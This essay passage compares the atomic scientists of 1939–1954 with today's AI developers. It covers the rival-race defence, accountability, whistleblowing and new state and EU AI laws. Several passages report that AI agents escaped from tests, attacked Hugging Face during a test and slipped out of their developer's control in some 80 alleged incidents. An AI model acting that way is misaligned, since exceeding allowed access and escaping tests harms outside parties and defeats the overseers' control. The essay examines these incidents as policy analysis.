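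Organisation doesn't explain much about why some warnings achieved more than others either, since Szilard gathered signatures in a secret laboratory about as well as his colleagues later organised a federation. Having a patron in government helped. McMahon gave the scientists' campaign a bill to support, and Bush could turn Oliphant's visit into a programme, but the July 1945 petition had to pass through Groves, who had the most reason to stop it. Access to the public later gave the scientists a way round him. The campaign of 1945–46 also benefited from coming after Hiroshima, when every senator knew what an atomic bomb could do and the people who had made it were celebrities.

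The result also depended heavily on what the scientists wanted. Officials acted on advice to build a bomb, although it took them two years, and ignored advice to delay using it. Even the McMahon Act did not require officials to give up anything they wanted to build. Fermi and Turner came closest to restraint before 1963, but they gave up only a publication. It is hard to say that a better channel to officials would have made the Franck Report succeed, because Truman could have read all of it and still ordered the attack.

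Ord concludes that the atomic scientists had considerable foresight and some notable successes, but were "not obviously creating good effects overall". He counts their technical work among the harms, since it ended up in Soviet hands and hastened the arms race. This is a fair judgement of the group, but somewhat hard on Bohr and Franck, whose proposals nobody tried.

We cannot know what would have happened without Einstein's letter, or if a petition had reached Truman, so Wellerstein's doubts about the letter are as speculative as the popular story, as he admits. The eight efforts are also not independent tests, because the same few men, especially Szilard and Compton, appear in most of them. Many of the records also come from these men. Szilard is the source for Byrnes's remark about the two billion dollars, and Compton helped to publish the Chicago poll in 1948. The official history, Hewlett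 and Anderson's *The New World* (1962), is not independent either. According to a note on the book, the historians could use classified files, but commission officials could modify what they wrote.

AI researchers can already address the public, which the Chicago scientists could not do until August 1945, and the employees who signed the July 2026 letter have done so. But a coordinated slowdown is closer to the international agreement Bohr wanted than to the domestic law McMahon secured, because a rival would have to consent and a government would have to hold back a technology it values. The events of 1946 suggest that researchers have a better chance of getting a domestic law on who supervises the companies, which Congress could pass without China's agreement.

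## Whether fear of a rival justified the work

Most of the scientists who tried to restrain the atomic bomb in 1945 had helped to build it because they feared that Germany would get one first. AI developers now offer the same defence, with China or a less careful company in Germany's place. This defence combines a factual claim, that the rival is developing the technology, with a moral claim, that this justifies going ahead. Being right about the rival is not enough to justify the work, though a scientist who is wrong about the rival may not be at fault.

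### What the Allies feared and what Germany decided

When Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls told the British government in 1940 that a bomb was practical, they added that Britain might not want to use it, because the fallout would kill many civilians. But they thought it "quite conceivable" that Germany was developing the weapon, and no shelter would protect people from it. In a passage that Tallarita quotes, they wrote that the best reply would be a threat to retaliate with a similar bomb. Their argument for having a bomb as a deterrent depended only on the possibility of a German one.

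The scientists had good reason to fear a German bomb. Chemists in Berlin had discovered fission, Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized, and Werner Heisenberg was still working in Germany. Joseph Rotblat recalled in IEER's *Always the Target* that the scientists never worried about a Japanese bomb, only about what Heisenberg and his colleagues were doing. As late as 1944, General Groves warned Eisenhower that the Germans might spread radioactive poisons on the Normandy beaches, and the Army prepared special equipment in case they did.

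Germany had decided long before then not to try to build a bomb. Early in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and it gave up control of the research. That June, Heisenberg and other physicists met Albert Speer, the armaments minister, who later recalled that they estimated a bomb would take three or four years. Speer was short of materials and workers, so he backed modest research on a reactor. According to his memoirs, the bomb came up only once in the 2,200 recorded points of his conferences with Hitler, though people often say that Hitler rejected it.

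Historians still argue about the German physicists' motives. The London Review of Books' *War on Heisenberg* cites secret recordings that British officers made of captured German scientists in 1945 as further evidence that the scientists had wanted a reactor, and that Heisenberg apparently thought a bomb wasn't feasible. Others think he made mistakes or deliberately held back. Whatever the reason, the Germans never even got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi had done in Chicago in December 1942.

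Groves took charge of the American project three months after Speer's meeting. On Toby Ord's figures, about 99 per cent of the American spending came after that, when Germany was no longer trying to build a bomb.

The Allies could not have judged from a few small deliveries of heavy water in 1942 whether a large German programme would follow. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) claims that by that summer British intelligence knew Germany was sending its heavy water to only two addresses, a physics institute in Berlin and a factory in Leipzig, and failed to tell the Americans. The article treats this as confirmation that the German work was still experimental. But the American work looked much the same that summer, and Fermi would soon build his reactor under the stands of a university sports ground.

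Secrecy made mistakes more likely on both sides. Wellerstein (2013) notes in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* that much of the project's secrecy was meant to keep Germany from learning of it. According to a postwar report in Time, the German physicists believed that the Allies were even further from a bomb than they themselves were.

### What the Alsos mission found

In the autumn of 1943 Groves set up Alsos, a team of soldiers and scientists who would follow the Allied armies and find out how far Germany had got towards an atomic bomb. Colonel Boris Pash commanded it. Its chief scientist was Samuel Goudsmit, a Dutch-born physicist who had not worked on the Allied bomb and so could reveal nothing about it if the Germans captured him.

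The team reached Strasbourg on 25 November 1944 and found the papers of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, one of Heisenberg's closest colleagues. The papers showed that Germany had no practical way to enrich uranium and had never got beyond experiments. Goudsmit concluded that Germany had no bomb and was "not likely to have one in any reasonable time".

Preston (2017) dates the Allies' certainty later, to shortly before Germany's surrender in May 1945. The dates differ because Goudsmit's team was sure before its superiors were. The German offensive in the Ardennes in December 1944 had surprised Allied intelligence, which made people doubt its other findings. Investigators even examined the site of an unusually destructive V-2 rocket explosion near Antwerp to make sure it was not a small nuclear one. On 16 March 1945 Groves wrote that the Strasbourg evidence tended to confirm "that the Germans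 are now behind us".

Few people at Los Alamos learned any of this officially. Rotblat heard it from James Chadwick but could not pass it on when he resigned. Goudsmit, who did know, later recalled telling an officer that the Allies would not need to use their own bomb now. The officer replied that if they had such a weapon, they would use it.

### Why the work continued

Most people publicly justified the work by pointing to the war with Japan. This was a serious reason, since a bomb might end the war and save many lives, but it had nothing to do with fear that a rival would build one first. The project's intelligence staff thought Japan did not have enough uranium, industry or trained physicists to build a bomb. Officials had also been considering Japan as a target for longer than the scientists realised. In May 1943 the committee overseeing the project discussed a first target and favoured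 the Japanese fleet at Truk, in the Pacific, partly because the Japanese would be less able than the Germans to learn from a bomb that failed to explode.

Some officials wanted an advantage over the Soviet Union. Groves testified in 1954 that within about two weeks of taking charge of the Manhattan Project he had regarded Russia as the enemy. His actions in the spring of 1945 support his account. In March he arranged for 612 American bombers to attack a uranium-processing plant at Oranienburg, which Soviet troops were about to reach. In April the Alsos mission removed about 1,000 tons of uranium ore from Stassfurt, also in the future Soviet zone.

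Many scientists had more personal reasons for staying. Rotblat wrote in his 1985 memoir that colleagues most often told him they wanted to find out whether their calculations were right. Some agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. Robert Wilson, who led one of the laboratory's research divisions, later said he regretted that leaving when Germany surrendered had not occurred to him. Both men were recalling events decades later, after they had come to oppose nuclear weapons, but their accounts are consistent with the laboratory's faster pace after Germany's defeat.

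The scientists went to Los Alamos because of the German threat. Few would have left a university in 1943 out of curiosity about a bomb, or to gain an advantage over an ally. By the time the threat faded, they had colleagues, half-finished experiments and another enemy to keep them there. Fear of Germany was a reasonable defence of the work in 1941, but the work of 1945 needed a new one.

### Belfield on races that were not races

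Albert Einstein came to regret his letter to Roosevelt. Cirincione recounts in *History of the Nuclear World, Part I* that Einstein said after the war that if he had known Germany would fail to build an atomic bomb, "I would have done nothing". Haydn Belfield, who studies the risks of advanced AI, drew a general warning from this regret in a 2022 essay. He compares Leo Szilard with Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear strategist at RAND who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, and argues that both well-meaning men joined a race against a totalitarian enemy that was not racing.

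For Ellsberg, the race was to close the "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. The Soviets launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, and a month later the Gaither Report warned President Eisenhower that America was falling behind in long-range missiles. Intelligence officers expected the Soviets to have several hundred as early as 1959, perhaps enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. Ellsberg worked seventy-hour weeks at RAND and didn't join its generous pension plan because he doubted he would live to collect a pension.

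In 1961 a new estimate ended the scare. Ellsberg remembered it as finding four Soviet missiles, against about 40 American ones. The declassified estimate from that September gives 10 to 25 launchers, still a tiny fraction of what RAND had feared. Khrushchev had been bluffing about how fast his factories were producing missiles. Belfield thinks the false alarm brought the American build-up forward by about five years.

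He also gives an example from the other side. In the 1970s the Soviet Union secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. It assumed that the United States would cheat on the treaty banning these weapons, but President Nixon had closed the American programme.

Belfield's account of Germany is well supported, and he accepts that the atomic scientists were arguably right to join, given what they knew. His suggestion that they brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade is much more speculative. It assumes that no government would have paid for a bomb in peacetime, and Stalin might well have done so. Belfield also chose his main examples because they were mistakes. He acknowledges that the Americans made the opposite mistake about the first Soviet bomb, which came years earlier than they expected. Together, the cases suggest that neither fear nor complacency is a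 good guide to what a rival is doing.

Some readers of this history think that AI developers face a real race. *Notes on Dark Sun*, an essay on Rhodes's sequel about the hydrogen bomb, finds the later contest with the Soviet Union a better match for AI, because each country expected the technology to give the other the upper hand and the leading laboratories leaked secrets. If so, the claim that there is a race has more support than it did in 1944. But the Manhattan Project, begun as a race against Germany, also helped the Soviet Union build its bomb. Windows on Theory cites Rhodes's estimate that stolen American details saved Soviet scientists about two years.

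### Tallarita on the builders' motives

Roberto Tallarita begins his November 2026 essay by asking why anyone would build something they believe could destroy civilisation, a question he says he thinks about every day. He lists reasons drawn from Rhodes's history and describes the list as partial.

Tallarita first considers the idea that the bomb was inevitable. Oppenheimer said that people find the deep things in science "because it was possible to find them", and Rhodes likewise thought that scientists could not have kept fission from the generals. Tallarita then considers the fear that an enemy will build the weapon. Chadwick realised in the spring of 1941 that some country was bound to make the bomb, and he started taking sleeping pills, which he said in 1969 he had taken every night since. A third reason is that governments come to see the bomb as a mark of national power and resent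 being told that only others may have it.

Finally, people can understand a danger without quite believing in it. In 1904 the chemist Frederick Soddy told an audience that whoever learned to release the energy in atoms could destroy the earth, but he did not think it likely. Tallarita similarly admits that he has worried about superintelligence since 2015, but that the worry has not meaningfully affected his choices in life.

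Fear of an enemy is the only one of these reasons that does much to justify building something dangerous. The others only explain why people do it. The claim that superintelligence is inevitable also undermines the argument from fear. If everyone will soon have superintelligence whatever anyone does, a developer who hurries changes only when it arrives and who gets it first, and being first has to be worth the extra danger. Even Alexandr Wang of Meta, who has strong commercial reasons to call superintelligence inevitable, urged the industry that same month to rethink that assumption, according to Common Dreams.

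### China and the company next door

American officials and defence contractors name China most directly, as the congressional commission on China and Alex Karp of Palantir have done. People inside AI companies are more likely to distrust one another, as Jacob Coxon described at Anthropic.

This distrust is older than Anthropic. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby points out in Persuasion's *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence* that the scientific founders of DeepMind met at a safety lecture. Sam Altman and Elon Musk then planned OpenAI as a more responsible alternative to DeepMind, and a group that thought OpenAI was not safe enough left to start Anthropic. Musk later founded xAI, after years of warning that AI might destroy humanity. Each new company gave the existing ones another competitor to worry about, so the developers helped create the rivalry they use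 to defend their work. Nothing similar happened in the war, because Germany didn't know it had a competitor.

In the same conversation, the interviewer, Yascha Mounk, recalls Geoffrey Hinton's remark that the thrill of discovery is impossible to resist, even for someone who fears the result. Mallaby is fairly forgiving, saying that people have always accepted risks from technology, or they would still be living in caves. But a person who tries a dangerous new machine usually risks her own life and perhaps her neighbours', not everyone's.

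Outsiders can at least estimate how far China lags. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, calculated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. In December, thezvi still assumed, in a passing remark in *AI #197*, that American companies' closed models had a large lead, but did not measure it.

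Epoch's figure compares the models that companies have released by their scores on many tests. The true gap may be wider if American companies hold back stronger models, or if Chinese developers tune theirs to do well on well-known tests. It would be narrower if a Chinese laboratory had a secret model. The figure also doesn't measure what the Chinese government intends. Still, it is much better evidence than Groves had. Many Chinese developers also publish their models for anyone to download, and in September 2025 a US government testing centre compared several DeepSeek models with American ones and found that DeepSeek's were behind on almost every test.

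A country with a lead has some time to be careful. Suppose American companies are seven months ahead and all pause development for three. If Chinese developers continue at the same speed, the lead shrinks to four months. If half of their progress comes from studying American models and papers, they advance only a month and a half during the pause, and the lead is still five and a half months. On these numbers, the rivalry with China is an argument against America alone halting for several years, but not against a few months of extra testing.

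Fear of China does not justify American companies racing one another. If OpenAI slowed down and Anthropic did not, the United States would still be ahead of China. The US government could also restrain both companies, whereas Roosevelt had no power over Heisenberg's work in Germany. Peggy Noonan, in her column in Mint, described AI's inventors as "mindlessly competing with the lab next door for the fattest IPO", which is harsh on some of them.

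### What would have to be true

A close rival does not by itself morally justify the work. A developer might put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent if she builds superintelligence first and 30 per cent if her rival does. She has a 40 per cent chance of being first if she works at a careful pace and a 70 per cent chance if she races.

- *Careful pace:* 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 30 = 26 per cent.
- *Racing, if haste adds no danger:* 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 30 = 23 per cent.

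Her better chance of winning lowers the risk by three percentage points, which is the increase in that chance (0.3) multiplied by the difference in danger between her and her rival (10 points). If haste adds more than three points of risk whoever wins, she should not race, even though she is safer than her rival.

An atomic bomb in Hitler's hands would have been so much more dangerous than one in Allied hands that even a small improvement in the odds of getting it first could justify the work. The difference in danger between two American AI companies is probably small. Philbrick (2026) reports that Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, and concluded that neither was "acting responsibly". If he is right and the risk of disaster is only two percentage points lower when the safer company wins, raising that company's chance of winning by 30 points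 reduces the risk by 0.6 of a point. Skipping a few tests to get ahead could add more risk than that.

The comparison with China is harder because there are two dangers. A Chinese government in control of superintelligence might use it in ways an American developer would hate, which could justify some haste. But if the main danger is that nobody can control such a system, it matters much less who builds it. A second uncontrollable AI would not protect anyone from the first, whereas Frisch and Peierls could hope that a British bomb would deter a German one.

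| What must be true | Germany, 1941 | Germany, early 1945 | China, 2026 | Another American company, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival is trying and could succeed | Reasonable to believe | No | It is building advanced AI; its aims are disputed | Yes |
| Stopping would let the rival win | Possibly | No | Not for a short pause | Often |
| The rival would be much more dangerous | Yes | Yes, but it had no bomb to use | Yes for misuse, less clearly for loss of control | Doubtful |
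| Getting there first would protect people | Yes, by deterrence | No German bomb to deter | Only if the winner keeps control | Only if the winner keeps control |
| No authority could stop both sides | Yes | Does not arise | Yes, without a treaty | No, since a law could |

A developer who relies on this defence can check much of it. She can test each new Chinese model and record the lag in months. Belfield suggests watching for leading researchers who suddenly stop publishing, and tracking government budgets and large concentrations of computing power. To learn whether haste is adding danger, she can count the tests her company shortened or dropped because a competitor was about to release something.

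People whose shares or budgets depend on the race should not be the ones who check a rival's progress. The checks should also start early, whereas Groves created Alsos more than a year after Speer's meeting with Heisenberg. The checkers should tell staff what they find, because an employee who took the job out of fear of a rival needs to know when that rival falls behind. At Los Alamos, that news reached Rotblat only because he was friends with Chadwick.

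## Who could be held to account, then and now

Learning that a rival has fallen behind changes little if nobody can make a developer act on it. General Groves wrote in March 1945 that the Germans were behind, but he continued the bomb project. Mark Bovens, a Dutch political scientist, wrote in 2007 that people are held to account when they must explain their conduct to an outside body that can question and judge them, and when they may face consequences. Company reform and government control differ most over who that outside body is. An AI company can choose its evaluators and negotiate their terms, but it can't choose the judge when a state sues it.

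### From the first decision to the last

The bomb project became a serious effort only when President Roosevelt backed it in the winter of 1941–42. By contrast, Sam Altman and Elon Musk did not need the federal government's permission to found OpenAI in 2015, and American companies still don't need a licence to train a model.

Congress paid for the bomb mostly without knowing it. The Army listed the money under vague headings such as "Expediting Production". In February 1944 the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, and two colleagues told three leaders of the House of Representatives what the money was for, and that June they told four senators, making seven of Congress's 531 members. AI's investors, by contrast, know what they are paying for. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites an August report that California had attracted $366 billion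 of AI venture capital this year, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, which gives California a reason to be lenient with the companies it regulates.

Groves and a small committee in Washington set the pace of the bomb project. In AI, each company's executives set its pace while watching their competitors, and nobody sets it for the industry. According to Peggy Noonan's column in Mint, when *Vanity Fair* asked Altman whether he would press a button that paused every company, he replied, "We'll need things like antitrust exemptions" before such discussions could begin.

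More people were involved in the decision to use the bomb than is commonly thought. Britain had a veto under a 1943 agreement and consented on 4 July 1945. Groves drafted the order of 25 July, and Stimson and the Army's chief of staff approved it. Under it, the air force was to drop the first bomb after about 3 August and further ones as soon as they were ready, so Truman gave no separate order for Nagasaki. The day after that attack, he forbade dropping another without his express authority.

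An AI company's executives decide when to release a model, and then its customers decide what to do with it. In her War on the Rocks article, Rebecca Gibbons sees the main danger in people using a released model for malicious purposes. The attack on Hugging Face came before either decision, during a test.

Hardly anyone answered for the harm the atomic bomb did. The US government promised to cover damage claims against DuPont, the chemical company that built and ran the Hanford plant for its costs plus one dollar. Japan gave up its citizens' claims against the United States in the 1951 peace treaty. A Tokyo court ruled in 1963 that the bombings had broken international law, but that the survivors who had sued could not get compensation. Congress did not include New Mexicans who lived downwind of the Trinity test in a compensation scheme until 2025. AI companies have no such protection, and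 people they harm can sue them. But these companies have far less supervision before they act than the makers of the bomb had.

### Noonan's argument and the missing mandate

Noonan contrasts government supervision of the bomb with the lack of it for privately developed AI. She writes that the US government "understood the exact nature of the science", kept control of nuclear technology at home and tried to slow its military spread abroad. In her account, AI has had no oversight from "a government representing the people and responsible for their physical safety", and no senior part of government has yet shown that it fully understands what the companies are doing. She concludes that AI's inventors should see themselves as Dr Frankenstein rather than Oppenheimer.

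She is right about who started AI, but too generous to the wartime government. Groves and Vannevar Bush understood the project well, but Truman did not learn what Hanford was for until he was president. Her claim that AI has had no oversight was also out of date when she made it on 8 October 2026. By then California had been enforcing a law on frontier AI for nine months, and European regulators had been able to inspect models for two months.

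Gibbons makes a more careful version of the argument by comparing the heads of AI companies with the American president. The president can order a nuclear attack alone, which most Americans dislike, according to polls she cites. But voters chose him, Congress can impeach him, the cabinet can begin removing him under the 25th Amendment, and officers can refuse an unlawful order. The heads of AI companies also make decisions that could harm millions, but they have "no democratic mandate" and answer to investors.

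The closest an AI company has come to an impeachment was in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Noonan repeats a *New Yorker* report that board members believed he had deceived them about internal safety protocols. Most of the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and within five days he was chief executive again. The board had the legal power to remove him but could not keep him out, which is a problem for any plan to reform companies that relies on their directors.

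A columnist in the Indian newspaper DT Next takes the argument further with a thought experiment borrowed from a colleague, in which the chief executives of Lockheed, Boeing, General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas have complete control of the nuclear arsenal at the start of the Cold War. Almost nobody would accept this, however able the executives were. The columnist points out that even the people who built nuclear weapons had no authority to use them, and wants "the instruments of potential apocalypse" under democratic control.

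The example is unfair to a company that sells an ordinary office assistant, because chatbots have far more uses than missiles. It is fairer to executives who say their product might kill everyone, because they accept its premise themselves. But the Cold War arsenal was under looser democratic control than the column implies. In the late 1950s, President Eisenhower secretly allowed some military commanders to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies without asking him first. An elected leader may also have personal interests. The same column cites a *Washington Post* report that President Trump's stake in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, grew in 2026 to between $13 million and $62 million.

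### How little the public knew

Critics of Noonan and Gibbons can reply that the wartime government's mandate was mostly a formality. In June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked newspapers and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy. Voters re-elected Roosevelt in November 1944 without knowing about the bomb project, and Truman had never run for president when he approved the bomb's use. Accountability, as Bovens defines it, requires that others can question the people in charge. Almost nobody outside the executive branch could do so, because hardly anyone knew about the project.

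The reply is accurate about the war years but less accurate about the years that followed. Once the bomb was no longer secret, Congress held hearings and passed a law within a year, which it could do because the government already owned the bomb. With AI, by contrast, the public learned of the attack on Hugging Face within days and has read the warnings of the people who build the models, but for a long time it had few legal means to act on either.

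A mandate therefore seems to be worth much less without openness. This is another reason to prefer ordinary public law to a secret government project. Public law can also make up for an executive's lack of a mandate. Nobody elects the head of an airline, but the airline has to satisfy inspectors who get their powers from an elected legislature.

### What dissent cost

The best-known case of a government punishing an atomic scientist began in December 1953, when Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told Oppenheimer that his security clearance was in doubt. Kenneth Nichols, who had handled Szilard's petition for Groves in 1945, signed the letter of charges. It listed Oppenheimer's Communist friends and relatives, most of whom the Army had known about when it hired him, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb in 1949. Oppenheimer could have left quietly but asked for a hearing.

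A board of three men heard Oppenheimer's case in April and May 1954. The FBI had tapped his telephone and reported on his conversations with his lawyers. His lawyers had no clearance, so they could not read some of the documents the commission's lawyer used to question him. The board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commission agreed by four votes to one on 29 June, a day before his contract as an adviser was due to end. He kept his post as head of a research institute in Princeton but never advised the government on secret work again.

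The case against Oppenheimer involved more than dissent, since he admitted that he had lied to security officers in 1943 about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union. But the procedure was so unfair that the Energy Department, the commission's successor, cancelled the decision in 2022, 55 years after his death.

Interconnects' *AI researchers' challenges* treats the hearing as the point when scientists began to lose their place in government decisions on security. It describes the proceedings as public, but the board met behind closed doors and the commission published the transcript afterwards. The loss of influence was also less general than the piece suggests, since Eisenhower appointed a full-time science adviser three years later, after Sputnik. The hearing showed other scientists that advice against a weapon could later count as evidence against the person who gave it.

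Szilard imagined being tried for his part in the atomic bomb in "My Trial as a War Criminal", a short story he published in 1949. In the story, the Soviet Union has defeated the United States with a surprise germ attack and offers Szilard a choice between working for Soviet science and standing trial. He chooses the trial and tells the court that he opposed using the bomb on cities. The court dismisses his evidence because he might have said the opposite in other documents he drafted, which are still secret. It convicts him, and another court convicts Truman, on the grounds that before 1945 it was not customary to drop atomic bombs on cities.

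The story is partly a joke about victors' justice, since the judges' own country has just won by spreading disease. But it also makes a serious point about dissent in secret. When Szilard tried to publish his real petition in August 1945, the Army classified it, so for years he could not show the public what he had asked Truman to do. In the story, protest is also not a complete defence for someone who helped start the work, a charge Szilard made against himself more sharply than anyone else did.

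The risk to AI researchers has mostly been financial. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that spring, refused to sign although he expected this to cost him about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. He kept his shares after Altman apologised, said he had not known about the threat, and dropped it.

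On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

1. Never forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away shares.
2. Give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
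3. Let staff criticise the company openly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Don't retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

They argued that existing whistleblower laws were not enough, because those laws mainly protect people who report crimes, and many of the dangers they worried about involved nothing illegal. The fourth request is the most contentious because it would give a lot of power to employees, who could publish secrets whenever they thought the proper channels had failed. A company can reasonably ask who decides whether those channels have failed.

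California's law SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, grants part of what the letter asked for. It protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents when they report a major danger to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also set up an anonymous channel for such reports. But this protection doesn't cover reports to the press, and it would probably not have covered Jacob Coxon, because he worked on training models and published his warning on X.

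Other states have found it hard to go further. A Utah bill would have let AI whistleblowers sue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). It passed a House committee without opposition, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. The bill's Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to try again, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

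War on the Rocks recounts that Anthropic lost its Department of Defense contract because it objected to uses of its models connected with surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. The department then designated the company a "supply chain risk", which courts found unlawful. This is the closest modern parallel to Oppenheimer's hearing, because in both cases the government used security powers against a dissenter. Anthropic could take the government to court within months, whereas no judge ever ruled on Oppenheimer's case.

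### Legal duties in December 2026

Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, so most new American duties come from states. California's SB 53 requires frontier AI companies to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains. Large developers must also follow the framework they publish. The state can therefore enforce safety policies that were once voluntary promises, with penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

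The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has already tried to use California's AI safety law against OpenAI. It complained that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including on loss of control, and had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the complaint is right, the state could fine OpenAI for breaking its own policy. A company can still rewrite its framework, as Anthropic did with its scaling policy in February, but it has to publish the new version and give its reasons.

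The laws California passed in 2026 deal with other dangers. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, lists one on children's safety with companion chatbots and another on toys that contain these chatbots. Neither had taken effect when the office published the list in October.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and places its heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. Those developers must register with a new state office, publish a safety framework and explain how they protect unreleased models from theft. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that they must also summarise the catastrophic risks from using their models internally every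 three months. That requirement is useful because OpenAI had not released the models that attacked Hugging Face.

Under the RAISE Act, a company has 72 hours to report a critical incident, or 24 if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The 72 hours start when the company learns of facts that make an incident reasonably likely, so the deadline would have done little to speed up OpenAI's realisation in July that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face.

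The law also defines some incidents narrowly. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes categories such as loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. The agents at Hugging Face injured nobody, so a similar attack next year might have to qualify under another part of the definition. According to the same article, the reports are exempt from New York's public records law, so voters may not learn what companies tell officials.

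Illinois will have a similar law, SB 315, from the start of 2027. Unlike the California and New York laws, it also requires independent audits of whether companies comply. Companies have invited in evaluators under the White House Accord, but the Illinois audits are a legal duty from which they can't withdraw.

New York's penalties are small for companies of this size. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than half an hour. The European Union can fine the same company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue, or $600 million, which is about eleven days' revenue.

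The EU gained enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission can evaluate models and restrict access to them. On 6 November, its AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from tests. *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (ECO, 2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, as saying that the companies had reported incidents but that Brussels lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She thought the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

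It is less clear how far the Commission has gone. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) repeated a Euronews report in October that the AI Office was investigating both companies, and noted that lawyers dispute how far the law reaches. Virkkunen later said that the first step is always a request for information and that investigations are possible, which suggests that no formal investigation had begun by November. The law's main duties apply to models on the European market, so it may be harder to use against experiments inside an American laboratory.

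The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, is investigating the AI industry. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of about 50 pages each for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and marketing. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that on 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic began presenting its share offering to investors that same day, and had just warned them that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny. An agency can choose its target for bad reasons even when its questions are justified.

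The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable for harm when cybersecurity tests they set up end in hacks, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. But an agency that looks for misled or injured consumers is poorly suited to decide whether a company should start training a more powerful model.

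### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. He alleges that the company tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards while assuring the public that it had strict controls. His two main claims, public nuisance and unfair competition, rely on laws much older than frontier AI. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the practices he considers risky.

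The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that Bonta counts at least 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of agents, and that he accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information". OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. The company also said it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet tested the allegations. If Bonta is right, the case shows what a court can add to an evaluator's visit, because a judge can order a company to hand over documents and punish it for refusing.

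Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group rather than Altman or any of his colleagues. The state laws also place their duties mainly on companies. This partly solves the problem of many hands, since a court can fine a company without working out which of its employees caused the harm. But shareholders may then pay for an executive's decision, and nobody at the company has to lose anything personally.

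### Who may change the rules

The White House has tried to override state AI laws, but Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that its main attempts have been an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute. In Congress, the original version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in incident reporting, audits and openness about risk. One of its sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, now wants to allow stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Her revised version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

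Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress on 3 January 2027, when any bills not yet passed lapse. This gives them the power to issue subpoenas, and Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, expect them to use it widely against technology companies. Congress could then question AI executives under oath while they are still building the technology. It held no comparable hearings on the bomb until after Hiroshima.

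In the table, "then" means 1942 to 1954, and the last column gives something the actor can't easily be held to account for today.

| Actor | Then: answerable for what, and to whom | Now: answerable for what, and to whom | Main gap now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Breaches of secrecy, to the Army; later also past associations and advice, to the Atomic Energy Commission | Breaches of confidentiality, to the employer; crimes, to the courts | Helping to build a model she believes is dangerous |
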